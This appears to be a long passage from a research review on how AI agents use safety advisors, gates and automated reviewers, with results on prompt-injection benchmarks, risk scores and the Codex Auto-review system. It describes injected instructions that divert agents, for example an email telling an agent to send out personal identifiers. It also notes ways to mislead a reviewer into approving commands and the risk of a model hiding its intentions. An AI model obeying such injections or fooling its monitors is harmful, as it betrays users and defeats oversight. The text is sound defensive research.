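It helped to have the model assess its peers in a separate step. The model first read only the history and summarised how reliable each peer had been, then used the summary when answering the new question. Without any extra training, this raised one small model's accuracy on programming problems from 50.0% to 75.7%. But it also made models more vulnerable when a reliable peer suddenly failed. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles again, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%.

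The history contained only questions and the peers' answers, so the models had to work out who had been right. People who aren't told the correct answers judge advisors partly by whether the advisors agree with them. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments with 360 people, in which participants who learned the correct answers overwhelmingly chose accurate advisors over those who agreed with them. Without that feedback, participants' preferences varied widely.

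Agreement is a sensible clue to an advisor's accuracy if the advisor's errors are independent of one's own. Someone who is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions will agree 66% of the time with an advisor who is right on 90% of them, but only 54% of the time with one who is right on 60%. But an actor that judged its safety advisor by agreement would trust the advisor less each time the advisor caught one of the actor's mistakes.

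Capable models can learn from experience when mistakes have clear consequences. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had teams of four agents play a series of survival games. A team escaped only if one agent volunteered the correct four-part password, and an agent that volunteered a wrong one died. Agents could pay a coin to check a teammate's part of the password. One teammate followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong.

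When that teammate was always right, four of the six models checked the team's work 60–85% less than they did without memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed (6.2 to 5.7). When the teammate was right for three games and then failed twice, Opus averaged 2.5 checks.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at the scripted teammate when it failed twice in a row, but only 24%, about an equal share for a team of four, when the two failures were far apart. This suggests a safety advisor would lose more trust from two consecutive false alarms than from two spaced apart. The evidence is limited, since each failure pattern was tested in only ten runs and checking a teammate's work isn't the same as following its advice.

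Models can also notice a partner's record and still respond to it badly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests models on 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about working with imperfect partners. The rules are precise enough to calculate the best choice for each decision. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of scenarios, but Claude Sonnet 5 in only 62%.

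In a separate test with 36 pairs of histories, Sonnet changed its choice whenever the evidence called for it and otherwise kept it the same. But it made the best choice for both histories in only 86% of the pairs. In one case, it bought a safeguard it didn't need after a partner succeeded and an unnecessarily expensive one after the partner failed. It also bought a check in 15 of the 17 scenarios where no check could improve its later decisions.

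### What a risk score needs

A safety advisor could give its confidence as a risk score, which helps only if the score is accurate and the actor responds to it in proportion. An advisor is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated advisor assigns a 60% risk to each draft in a group, about 60% of those drafts are harmful.

In the earlier example, 180 of the advisor's 670 warnings about 10,000 drafts are correct. Suppose 250 of the warnings rest on strong evidence and 160 of those are correct (64%), while the other 420 rest on weak evidence and only 20 are correct (5%). If harm is ten times as bad as losing the benefit of publishing, the actor should stop when the risk of harm is above 9%. It should therefore follow the warnings based on strong evidence and disregard the rest.

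If the actor responds only to wording, stopping when a warning sounds confident and publishing when it sounds hesitant, the result depends on how the advisor writes.

| How the advisor words its warnings | Harmful drafts published | Safe drafts dropped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident on strong evidence, hesitant on weak | 40 | 90 | 490 |
| Always confident | 20 | 490 | 690 |
| Always hesitant | 200 | 0 | 2,000 |
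| Hesitant on strong evidence, confident on weak | 180 | 400 | 2,200 |

The advisor has the same evidence in every row. When the advisor always sounds confident, the actor drops 400 more safe drafts to stop 20 more harmful ones. When the advisor always hedges, the actor ignores all 180 correct warnings and does no better than it would without an advisor. In the last row, the actor would do better without the advisor.

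Calibration alone isn't enough. An advisor that gave all 670 warnings a 27% risk would be calibrated, but the actor would have to stop at every one, at a total cost of 690. Scores calibrated on a test set where half the drafts are harmful will also be much too high in ordinary work.

Developers can train a model to give calibrated confidence scores. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) does this with a logarithmic reward for models that debate one another. In the standard form of this reward, a model that states a confidence of *p* receives log *p* if it is right and log(1 − *p*) if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time receives −0.61 on average if it states 70%, but −0.93 if it states 95%, so its average reward is highest when its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

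The same work also trains models to use one another's scores, because stating confidence doesn't ensure that others respond to it appropriately. Even exact probabilities may not help much. In 24 of their scenarios, Chu and Huang gave models the correct probabilities for their partners' reliability. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones.

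A developer can test how an actor responds to risk scores by showing it the same draft several times with different scores, such as 2%, 8%, 27% and 64%. If the threshold is 9% and the actor has no other information about the draft, it should publish at the two lower scores and stop at the two higher ones. The developer can then keep the score fixed and change the wording or the label to measure how much each affects the decision.

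## Do agents that use tools act on a safety model's predictions?

An accurate risk score prevents harm only if the actor asks for it and responds sensibly to it. Zhao and colleagues studied this sequence in agents carrying out multi-step tasks. The actors were GPT-5.6-terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B. Each model worked in three setups: alone, with an advisor it could consult about any planned action, and behind a gate that checked its actions before they ran.

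The advisor received a planned action and the safety rules, then forecast the action's immediate result and any risks that might follow later. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) had proposed this kind of forecast in *SafePred* because some harm is delayed. For example, an agent that changes a computer's version of Python to get one project running may break other services that depend on the old version. Zhao and colleagues used the same model as both actor and advisor in most of their tests, so the advisor probably missed many of the same risks as the actor.

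### The tasks and their scores

The digital workflows come from a benchmark that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*. It contains 210 ordinary, harmless requests in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and legal compliance. While carrying out a request, the agent could open a record it has no permission to see, use a forbidden tool or pass information to the wrong recipient. Each task includes plausible wrong targets.

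Zhao and colleagues report two main scores for these tasks, both out of 100. The safety score starts at 100 and loses points for each breach of the rules on tools, records and information, so a score of 77 doesn't mean that 77% of runs were safe. The completion score gives credit, including partial credit, for the requirements the actor meets. An actor that does nothing can score 100 on safety. Liu and colleagues guard against this by multiplying safety by a weighted average in which completion counts for 70%.

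The household tasks come from *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 161 scenarios in a simulated home. An agent might have to wipe a stained plate before putting an apple on it, or turn off the stove after cooking. The benchmark checks whether the agent takes each precaution at the right time, so wiping the plate after the apple is on it doesn't count. The main measure here is *safe success*, the share of scored runs in which the agent completed the task and passed every safety check.

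### Optional advice and gates in digital workflows

The table shows the results for the digital workflows.

| Actor | Safety, alone | Safety, optional advice | Safety, gate | Completion, alone | Completion, optional advice | Completion, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
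| GPT-5.6-terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Optional advice changed safety by between −3.4 and +2.6 points, while the gate raised it for all four actors, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. The gate lowered completion by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT-5.6-terra, but by little or nothing for the other two. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) likewise found that intervening just before an action runs works much better than putting safety instructions in the prompt.

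Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. Zhao and colleagues also gave Qwen advisors built on Gemini and DeepSeek models, and reported a separate score for Qwen working alone each time. Those scores were 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4, so a change of two points may be chance. Qwen's loss from optional advice is less likely to be chance, because its safety fell with all three advisors, by 3.4 to 5.9 points. The gate raised Qwen's safety by 8.3 points when Qwen was its own advisor and by only 2.7 and 3.7 with the outside models, so in this case an advisor from another company didn't help more.

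The gate also increased average token use 6.3 times, from about 135,000 tokens (the units of text that models read and write) per workflow for an actor working alone to 850,000. The gate requires a separate forecast for every proposed action, including each revision after a block. Optional advice roughly doubled token use.

### Mixed results in household tasks

In the household tasks, safe success under the gate rose only for Gemini, from 20.4% to 33.0%. It fell by 0.6 points for Qwen, 1.5 for GPT-5.6-terra and 7.1 for GLM. Even Gemini's gain is doubtful, because the percentages fit 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs for Gemini alone and 31 in 94 with the gate. If the gate kept Gemini from finishing the unscored runs, counting those runs as failures would erase the gain.

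GPT-5.6-terra's safe success on household tasks fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when it could consult an advisor. The model never consulted the advisor in these tasks, so advice can't have caused the fall. Either the difference is due to chance or offering an advisor changed how the model worked. Because safe success changed by 5.5 points without any advice, most of the other differences on household tasks are too small to interpret.

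### From asking to acting

Zhao and colleagues also recorded what happened when actors could choose whether to consult. These are the results for the digital workflows.

| Actor | Runs in which it consulted the advisor | Advice after which it changed its action | Corrections from unsafe to safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47.5% | 95.3% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.9% | 89.9% | 20.0% |
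| GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.8% | 90.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 25.0% | 88.1% | 0.0% |

The actors seem to have asked for advice fairly often, almost always reacted to it and seldom become safer. The percentages behind these findings have different denominators, so they shouldn't be multiplied together. The consultation rate is the share of runs in which the actor asked at least once. The rate of changed actions is the share of pieces of advice after which the actor changed its action, so a run with five consultations can count five times.

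Zhao and colleagues describe the correction rate as the percentage of recorded corrections from unsafe to safe, but do not state what it is a percentage of. If the denominator is all advice given, a low rate may be harmless, since many of the planned actions were probably already safe. If it is only the unsafe actions, the actors failed to correct at least 80% of them. The figures are also consistent with very small samples, such as one correction in five, six or eight, so the ranking of the actors may mean little.

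The high rate of changed actions is also weak evidence that the advice had an effect, because the experiment doesn't show how often the actors would have changed their plans without it. In one recorded run, the advisor put the risk at zero, but its forecast still came with a request for a safer action. If every forecast came with that request, it would have prompted actors to replace actions that were already safe.

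In *RAIL Guard* (2026), agents revised their plans after safety feedback in 31 cases and never switched to a different unsafe action. With so few cases, the true rate of such switches could still be as high as about 10%.

In household tasks, the actors consulted the safety model in only 0 to 16% of runs. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) had already reported similar underuse. It gave nine models a simulator for trying out actions before taking them. On questions about images, five of the nine used it less than 1% of the time. In tasks requiring a series of actions, such as pushing boxes or steering a robot arm, average use ranged from 7% of runs for a small Qwen model to nearly 100% for Llama 4 Maverick.

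### Would better forecasts help?

An agent may be right to ignore a poor forecast. Zhao and colleagues compared forecasts from seven models with recorded runs. The forecasts covered up to six actions ahead in the workflows and up to three in the household tasks. Because most actions were safe and easy to classify, some models had high overall accuracy even though they missed many of the risky ones. Several caught far fewer risks when they had to forecast beyond the current action.

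Poor forecasts can't be the whole explanation, though. For the tasks with a series of actions, Qian and colleagues' simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. Access to it still lowered average success for six of the nine models. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator most, and its average success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Performance dropped further when models had to simulate before acting. Many got stuck repeating actions or kept revising their plans without making progress.

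These experiments measured task completion, not safety, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The two strongest models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, gained one or two points. Newer models may therefore make better use of accurate predictions, but accurate predictions don't guarantee better decisions.

### Does the actor use what the advice says?

To find out whether the content of a forecast matters, Zhao and colleagues altered it before it reached the actor. With the draft report that contains personal identifiers, a normal forecast would warn about the disclosure and recommend removing them. In different tests, they

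- deleted the explanation
- replaced it with an irrelevant remark, such as that the workspace contains folders
- replaced it with filler of about the same length
- scrambled its key words
- inverted the whole forecast, so that a warning became an all-clear and an all-clear became a warning.

A further test ran the planned action in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the environment, and reported what actually happened. The table shows the Qwen results that the paper gives as numbers.

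| What the actor received | What the gate relied on | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | The advisor's risk judgement and score | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | The same judgement, without a score | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | The opposite judgement and score | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | A judgement based on the sandbox run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

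Qwen was at least as safe with irrelevant text as with real explanations. Zhao and colleagues conclude that actors don't always use predictions faithfully. But they ran all of these tests with the gate on, so the gate alone could have produced the safety gains. The gate relies on the advisor's original judgement, so it still blocks the unredacted report when the actor reads an irrelevant remark about folders.

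The gate may also have changed between tests. In at least one run, it compared the risk score with a threshold. The tests with deleted, irrelevant and filler text removed that score, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain how the gate decided without it. Only the test with scrambled words kept both the judgement and the score. In that test, GLM was safer than with normal forecasts but completed fewer tasks, while Gemini did worse on both measures.

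With inverted forecasts, the gate lets through exactly the actions that the advisor flags as dangerous, yet Gemini scored a perfect 100 on safety. This is probably because workflows take many steps and most of them are safe. The gate blocks the safe steps, so the actor seldom gets far enough to do any damage, and Gemini scored only 4.7 on completion. These scores are almost no evidence of whether the actors believed the forecasts, because the inverted gate would have had much the same effect on an actor that never read them.

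Completion is more informative. Qwen's completion score fell 10.5 points when irrelevant text replaced the explanations. If Qwen ignored explanations, its score would not have fallen, unless the gate had become stricter without its score. Qwen therefore seems to use the explanations, but mainly to find an acceptable way to finish the task after a block. On a rough version of Liu and colleagues' combined score, which multiplies safety by completion, Qwen gets 64 out of 100 alone, 70 with normal forecasts and 64 with irrelevant text. By this measure, a gate without relevant explanations was no better than no gate.

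Chen and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Without a guardrail, GPT-4o followed the safety rules in 93.2% of tasks with delayed risks and completed 22.7% of them. With a gate that didn't explain the risks, it followed the rules in every task but completed only 15.9%. This matters for systems that give reasons for blocking an action and invite a revision, such as the one in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), because they rely on the actor to use those reasons.

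The best evidence that an actor uses advice faithfully comes from Gemini. Deleting, replacing or scrambling the explanations lowered both its safety and its completion. Replacing ordinary forecasts with sandbox results raised its safety from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion from 88.2 to 89.7. Some of that gain may come from the gate, which also used the sandbox results to make its decisions. GLM and Qwen were no safer with sandbox results than with ordinary forecasts, partly because a sandbox run of one action can't prevent a violation several steps later.

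A cleaner test would switch the gate off and change only the text the actor reads. An actor that uses advice faithfully would stop more often after a specific warning than after an irrelevant remark.

### When an all-clear reassures the actor

Zhao and colleagues also examined recorded runs in which an actor consulted its advisor and received a risk score of zero. In one, the actor had prepared a compliance report and consulted the advisor because filing it was irreversible. The advisor looked for personal details such as dates of birth, found none and reported no violation. The actor then filed the report unchanged. The benchmark recorded a breach of a rule about access to another case, although the trace doesn't show that the filing caused the breach.

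In another run, an actor was about to submit an appeal to restore a video. After receiving a score of zero, it concluded that it had met all the conditions for the appeal and submitted it, and the benchmark again recorded a violation. A third actor took a zero score as support for publishing a document and published it without further checks. This time there was no violation, and earlier checks had already supported publication.

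In all three runs, the actor used the all-clear to confirm something it had already prepared. Qian and colleagues describe the same pattern in models answering questions about images. A model forms one guess and uses the simulator to illustrate it. If the guess is wrong, the illustration can make it look more plausible. They recommend that the model simulate several possible answers and compare them. Similarly, an actor could ask a safety advisor about both the planned action and an alternative, such as publishing the draft as it stands and publishing it without the case numbers.

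These traces show one way an advisor can cause harm by missing a risk, and a malicious advisor could exploit it. They don't show that the actors over-relied on the advisor, because nobody ran the same cases without the all-clear to see whether the actors would have checked more. The traces are also selected examples, and in workflows an actor kept its plan after only about 5 to 12% of the advice.

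An agent can also follow a warning and still do the dangerous thing, if the advisor proposes a remedy that can't work and then lowers its risk estimate without a good reason. In a household task, a gate stopped an agent from pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip. The advisor recommended switching the strip off. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still live, but the advisor now put the risk at 0.45, below the gate's threshold of 0.7. The gate let the action through, and the run failed both its safety check and its task.

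### The effect of a generic warning

An advisor might make an actor safer just by reminding it that safety matters. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a reminder without any specific advice. They ran 12 models through 1,072 scenarios in which a simulated user pressed the agent to cut corners. In one version of the instructions, they told the agent that it was trusted to operate independently. In the other, they told it that actions outside normal operations were prohibited and that it "must pay attention to the safety risks" of what it did.

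Most models behaved unsafely less often with the warning. The warning helped less when the danger came from misleading information or from errors that built up over a long task. This is unsurprising, since a general warning doesn't identify which record is wrong. The experiment had no neutral version, so the assurance of trust may have caused some of the difference by making agents less careful.

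Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o with and without a generic safety prompt. The prompt raised the share of tasks in which the model followed the safety rules from 87.0% to 95.0% on one benchmark and from 54.8% to 77.4% on another. But the share of tasks it completed fell from 22.0% to 16.0% on the first and from 63.1% to 54.8% on the second. Completion fell most on tasks with delayed risks, from 22.7% to 2.3%. Compliance on those tasks rose from 93.2% to 100%, but mostly because the agent completed so few of them.

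Reduced harm alone therefore doesn't show that an advisor's judgements are useful. To show that, its warnings have to reduce harm more than a fixed sentence that appears before every action, without a similar loss of completed work. Zhao and colleagues' optional advice didn't reliably make actors safer, and their experiments didn't include a fixed warning for comparison.

Correct, specific safety information can help an agent act safely much more than a general reminder can. Lu and colleagues gave household agents either a general reminder to consider hazards, an instruction to list the hazards before planning, or the exact safety conditions for the task. With the general reminder, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks, and 33.8% of tasks safely. When it had to list the hazards first, it completed only 53.8% of tasks, and the share completed safely stayed at 33.8%. With the exact conditions, it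 completed 76.3% of tasks, and 67.5% of tasks safely.

GPT-4o is an old model, and these conditions came from the benchmark's answer key, which no real advisor has. The agent also received them before it had planned anything, so it didn't have to change an earlier choice. Still, the result shows that an agent can act on detailed safety information with little loss in task completion.

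## Which ways of delivering safety advice change what agents do?

A safety advisor can give advice before the actor starts planning, as in Lu and colleagues' tests, or wait until the actor proposes an action or asks for help. Early advice arrives before the actor has a plan to defend, but later advice can address what the actor is about to do.

### Before the actor starts

Huang and colleagues built GuardAdvisor, an advisor that comments on a request before the main model answers it. They trained it in two stages on about 200,000 requests. In the first stage, it learned to imitate example labels and explanations, which made it too cautious. It judged 97.8% of harmful requests correctly but only 69.0% of harmless ones.

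The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones. Another language model gave the reward only when the label was right and the explanation supported it. With a simpler reward based on matching keywords, the advisor could have scored well by labelling a request harmful while explaining why it was harmless. After this stage, which also used more varied harmless requests, GuardAdvisor correctly judged 95.1% of harmless requests and 86.0% of harmful ones.

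The researchers tested the advice by comparing GPT-4o mini's answers with and without it. One set of requests tested robustness to distractions such as typos and slang. Another tested honesty by asking for things the model couldn't do, such as reporting live weather. The table shows how often each kind of answer won.

| Source of the advice | Robustness: with advice | Robustness: without | Honesty: with advice | Honesty: without |
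|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63.1% | 34.3% | 68.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.1% | 52.2% | 64.0% | 33.6% |
| GPT-4o | 39.5% | 59.1% | 54.5% | 44.1% |

A developer can't choose an advisor by its classification accuracy alone. GPT-4o classified requests slightly more accurately than GuardAdvisor (91.4% against 90.5% on average), but on the robustness requests, GPT-4o's advice made answers worse more often than better.

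Every request in these comparisons was harmless, so the win rates don't measure whether the main model heeds warnings. GuardAdvisor's comments worked more like tips, such as a note that odd spelling was only noise. Measuring whether the model heeds warnings would require comparing the effects of correct warnings and false alarms.

The advice adds little delay. Answers took 2 to 3% longer on average when one request in a thousand was harmful. The delay rose to 8 to 10% when one in ten was harmful, because the main model has to answer flagged requests a second time.

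Advice based only on the request can't cover what the actor finds later. An actor might be asked for a harmless aggregate report, then open an email that tells it to send the personal identifiers to an outside address. Security researchers call this a *prompt injection*, an attack that plants instructions in text the agent will read. An advisor has to look at the actor's next step to catch it.

### After the actor proposes an action

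*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) checks each action before it runs. A safety model reads the user's request, the actor's history and the proposed action. It writes a short analysis and judges whether the request is harmful, whether the action stems from an attack, and how safe the action is. If it finds a risk, the system passes this output to the actor, which can choose a different action. A common alternative ends the task as soon as the safety model detects an attack.

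The researchers tested both approaches with the same safety model on two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench (ASB). An attack succeeds if the actor carries out the injected task. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded: alone | Task ended | Feedback | User tasks completed: alone | Task ended | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 56.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
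| ASB, attack in the request | 82.3% | 5.5% | 6.8% | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| ASB, attack in a tool's output | 80.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |

Feedback stopped almost as many attacks as ending the task did, and the actor completed more of the user's work. It also completed more than it did with no protection, presumably because injected instructions no longer diverted it. The comparison between feedback and ending the task isn't exact, because the version that ended tasks also used a second model to filter inputs.

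The safety model limits how well the loop works. When Mou and colleagues replaced their safety model with Safiron, an existing one, 65.5% of the attacks in tool outputs still succeeded against GPT-4o.

They also tested whether the actor needs reasons. They gave the actor, Qwen2.5-14B, either the safety model's full output or only its rating of the action.

| What the actor received | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Harmful requests refused |
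|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.5% | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| Safety rating only | 26.0% | 52.5% | 79.5% |
| Full output | 7.0% | 58.1% | 95.5% |

A rating alone prevented most of the attacks but didn't help the actor complete the user's task. Adding the reasons for the rating prevented most of the remaining attacks and did help with the task. This is better evidence that explanations matter than the tests by Zhao and colleagues, where changing the forecast could also change what the gate did. Here the same safety model judged the actions in both versions, so the difference most likely comes from what the actor read. But the full output was also longer, and the researchers didn't compare it with irrelevant text of the same length.

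Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take in the feedback fully. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* gives an idea of how often, based on tests of existing safety models against prompt injection. The models detected 58.6% of attacks on average, but fewer than 38% of the detected attacks failed, and the actor completed the user's task in fewer than 3% of cases.

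### Proceed, refuse or update

The same researchers attribute part of this to limiting verdicts to "allow" or "block". When an injected email has contaminated a legitimate task, blocking everything stops the attack but also prevents the user from getting their report. Their system, TRIAD, adds a third verdict.

- *Proceed* lets the action run.
- *Refuse* is for requests that are harmful in themselves, and leads the actor to decline the task.
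- *Update* is for a legitimate task that has gone wrong. The actor receives an explanation that compares the user's aim with its current plan, and writes a new plan.

The safety model then checks the new plan the same way. If it hasn't approved a plan after three updates, the task ends. With the injected email, an update could tell the actor to ignore the email's instruction and finish the report.

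The researchers trained a small Qwen model to give these verdicts, using explanations written by GPT-5.4. The table compares the model before and after training. Each figure is an average over four actors and both places where an attacker could put the instructions.

| | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor alone | 74.4% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| TRIAD, untrained safety model | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
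| TRIAD, trained safety model | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

Training made the safety model less strict. It let through almost twice as many attacks, but actors completed far more of their tasks. For every 100 cases, training added about 5 successful attacks and 42 completed tasks, so the trained version is better only if a successful attack is less than about 8.5 times as bad as an unfinished task. The draft reports treated a successful attack as ten times as bad, which would put the stricter version slightly ahead.

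Actors usually needed only one further revision to get a verdict of proceed or refuse. This was the case for 93.4% of 1,885 updates, and only 2.5% reached the limit.

The benefit was smaller for GPT-5.1, which already resisted attacks fairly well. Adding TRIAD reduced the share of attacks in tool outputs that succeeded from 27.4% to 11.4% and raised task completion from 70.4% to 72.8%. These attacks explicitly told the actor to ignore its previous instructions, and subtler ones may be harder for a safety model to detect.

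*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* also retests the system from Mou and colleagues and reports much worse results than they did. With Kimi 2.5 as the actor and attacks in tool outputs, the system cut successful attacks from 60.2% to 2.9%, but completed tasks fell from 57.7% to 10.1%. The retest used different actors and gave no credit for partly finished tasks. It also describes the system's feedback as a generic hint to try safer tools, while Mou and colleagues describe a full analysis. If actors in the retest saw mainly the hint, the low completion rate would fit the earlier finding that a bare rating does little to help with the user's task. Each team's system performed best in that team's own tests, so a comparison by a third party would be more convincing.

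### When the safety model misses the hazard

Explanations can't help with a danger that the safety model doesn't detect. Each of the 45 tasks in *OSGuard* is an ordinary request with a hazard in the environment and no attacker. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the agent should leave the browser's other history alone.

The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4.5 behind a gate that used Gemini 3 Pro. When the gate blocked Claude, Claude received a short reason and could try again up to twice. Without the gate, Claude completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the gate, Claude completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the gate ended the other two runs, one that had been safe without it and one that had been unsafe. One other run changed from unsafe to safe.

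The other 15 unsafe runs stayed unsafe, probably because the gate missed the same hazards as the actor. When the researchers gave four safety models individual actions from these tasks, none classified more than 57% of them correctly. Gemini and Claude come from different companies, so choosing an outside safety model didn't remove the overlap in what they missed.

The results differ greatly from those of the injection tests, and the type of danger probably explains much of the difference. A safety model can find and quote the text of an injected instruction, whereas the danger in the browser is that the actor is careless about something the user never mentioned. A safety advisor that performs well against attackers may therefore do little about an actor's ordinary carelessness.

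### Reviews during everyday work

Dangers are more common in benchmarks than in ordinary work, where most actions are safe. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI reviews the actions of its coding agent, Codex, during ordinary work. Codex runs in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and its access to the network. It normally has to ask the user before going beyond those limits, but with Auto-review, a second agent running GPT-5.4 decides whether to allow it.

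OpenAI introduced this partly because some users approved requests without understanding them, and others switched the limits off to avoid the interruptions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a similar reason for a similar system, noting that people who face constant requests stop reading them closely.

An illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use follows 10,000 actions.

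- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7.
- After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times for the same work, instead of 3. Seven denials are too few to estimate reliably how often Codex recovers from one, but Trębacz and colleagues report that it finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials across the internal deployment.

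The wording of a denial is designed to produce this result. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue "the same outcome via workaround, indirect execution, or policy circumvention". It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Removing the identifiers from the unredacted report would satisfy this instruction, but superficial edits would not.

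A limit on denials reinforces the instruction, because each repeated attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Codex's turn ends after three denials in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews. Any approval resets the count of consecutive denials, so the second limit catches an actor that mixes denied requests with harmless ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a similar safeguard in its coding agent, which asks for the user's permission after repeated blocks.

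When a review times out, Codex also receives a message explaining that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Without this message, Codex might treat a technical fault as a warning. After a denial, users can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer may still deny it.

It is harder to tell how many of the seven denials were correct. The reviewer accepted 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had themselves approved, so it would have denied about 0.9% of them. Its denial rate in the snapshot was similar, at 7 in 720, or 1.0%. Many denials may therefore concern actions the user would have allowed, although users also approve dangerous actions. If so, some of the four "safer" routes were responses to false alarms. OpenAI also doesn't compare its denials with refusals that give no reasons, so we can't tell how much the reasons contributed to the recoveries.

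On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, such as transferring data by mistake or weakening security, and 99.3% of actions caused by the main kinds of prompt injection. As with the OSGuard tasks, injected instructions seem easier to catch than an agent's own overreach, though the gap here is much smaller.

The reviewer sees only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary, so it never examined the other 9,280, some of which could have damaged files that Codex had permission to edit. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer, and in their own testing they found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They warn that the system does not guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

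### Advice on request

An actor gets optional advice only when it asks, whereas a gate reviews everything that crosses its boundary. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) presents a product that uses optional advice. A cheaper model does the work and decides when to consult a stronger one, which returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The advice is about how to complete the task well, with no special focus on safety. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, Haiku, the smallest of the Anthropic models used, scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with advice from Opus, a much stronger model.

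Zhao and colleagues found that actors often didn't ask for safety forecasts. Anthropic had the same problem on coding tasks and tried a reminder. When an actor hadn't consulted the advisor in its first turn, Anthropic sent it a message suggesting that it do so if the task had a "non-obvious design decision" or an unexamined way to fail. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation reports the effects.

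| Actor | Consulted the advisor immediately after a reminder | Change in tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 98% | about 7 points higher |
| Sonnet | 74% | no measurable change |
| Opus | not given | slightly lower |

The reminder left the decision to the actor, but Haiku consulted the advisor almost every time. This suggests that low consultation rates can be easy to raise. The results for Sonnet show that more consultation doesn't necessarily bring more success.

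Timing explains part of this. The advisor sees only what has happened so far, so an actor that asks before reading the problem gets advice based on very little information. On tasks where actors normally first asked at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a 3 to 4 point drop in performance. An early consultation can also replace a better one later.

A firmer approach requires the actor to consult the advisor before it first writes a file or runs a command that changes something, even if the step seems easy. Instructions that included a version of this rule raised Haiku's success rate on coding tasks by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on a web browsing test by about 4. A similar rule raised Opus's scores by 7 to 10 points on tasks where it had consulted too little, but it caused needless consultations on other tasks, and the net effect on a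 mixture of tasks was roughly zero.

Such a rule is useful for safety because the type of action triggers it. Kumaran's work on confidence suggested that an actor may not seek advice about the actions it is most committed to. An actor that must consult the advisor before publishing anything has to do so even when it has high confidence in the draft.

The actor also can't choose what to tell Anthropic's advisor. It only signals that it wants advice, and the system sends the advisor the whole conversation, including every tool result. If the actor had overlooked case numbers in a draft, for example, it would leave them out of a summary, but the advisor could still find them in the file the actor had opened.

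Anthropic also suggests instructing actors to "give the advice serious weight", but to adapt if a recommended step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts a specific claim. If the actor has found evidence that points the other way, the suggested instructions tell it to consult the advisor again, describe the conflict and ask what would settle it, rather than silently switch to the advisor's view.

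These rules address both faults that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma. The first discourages the actor from dismissing advice because it already has a plan, and the last from giving in merely because another model disagrees. The second consultation could also show whether the advisor missed a piece of evidence or saw it and judged it unimportant.

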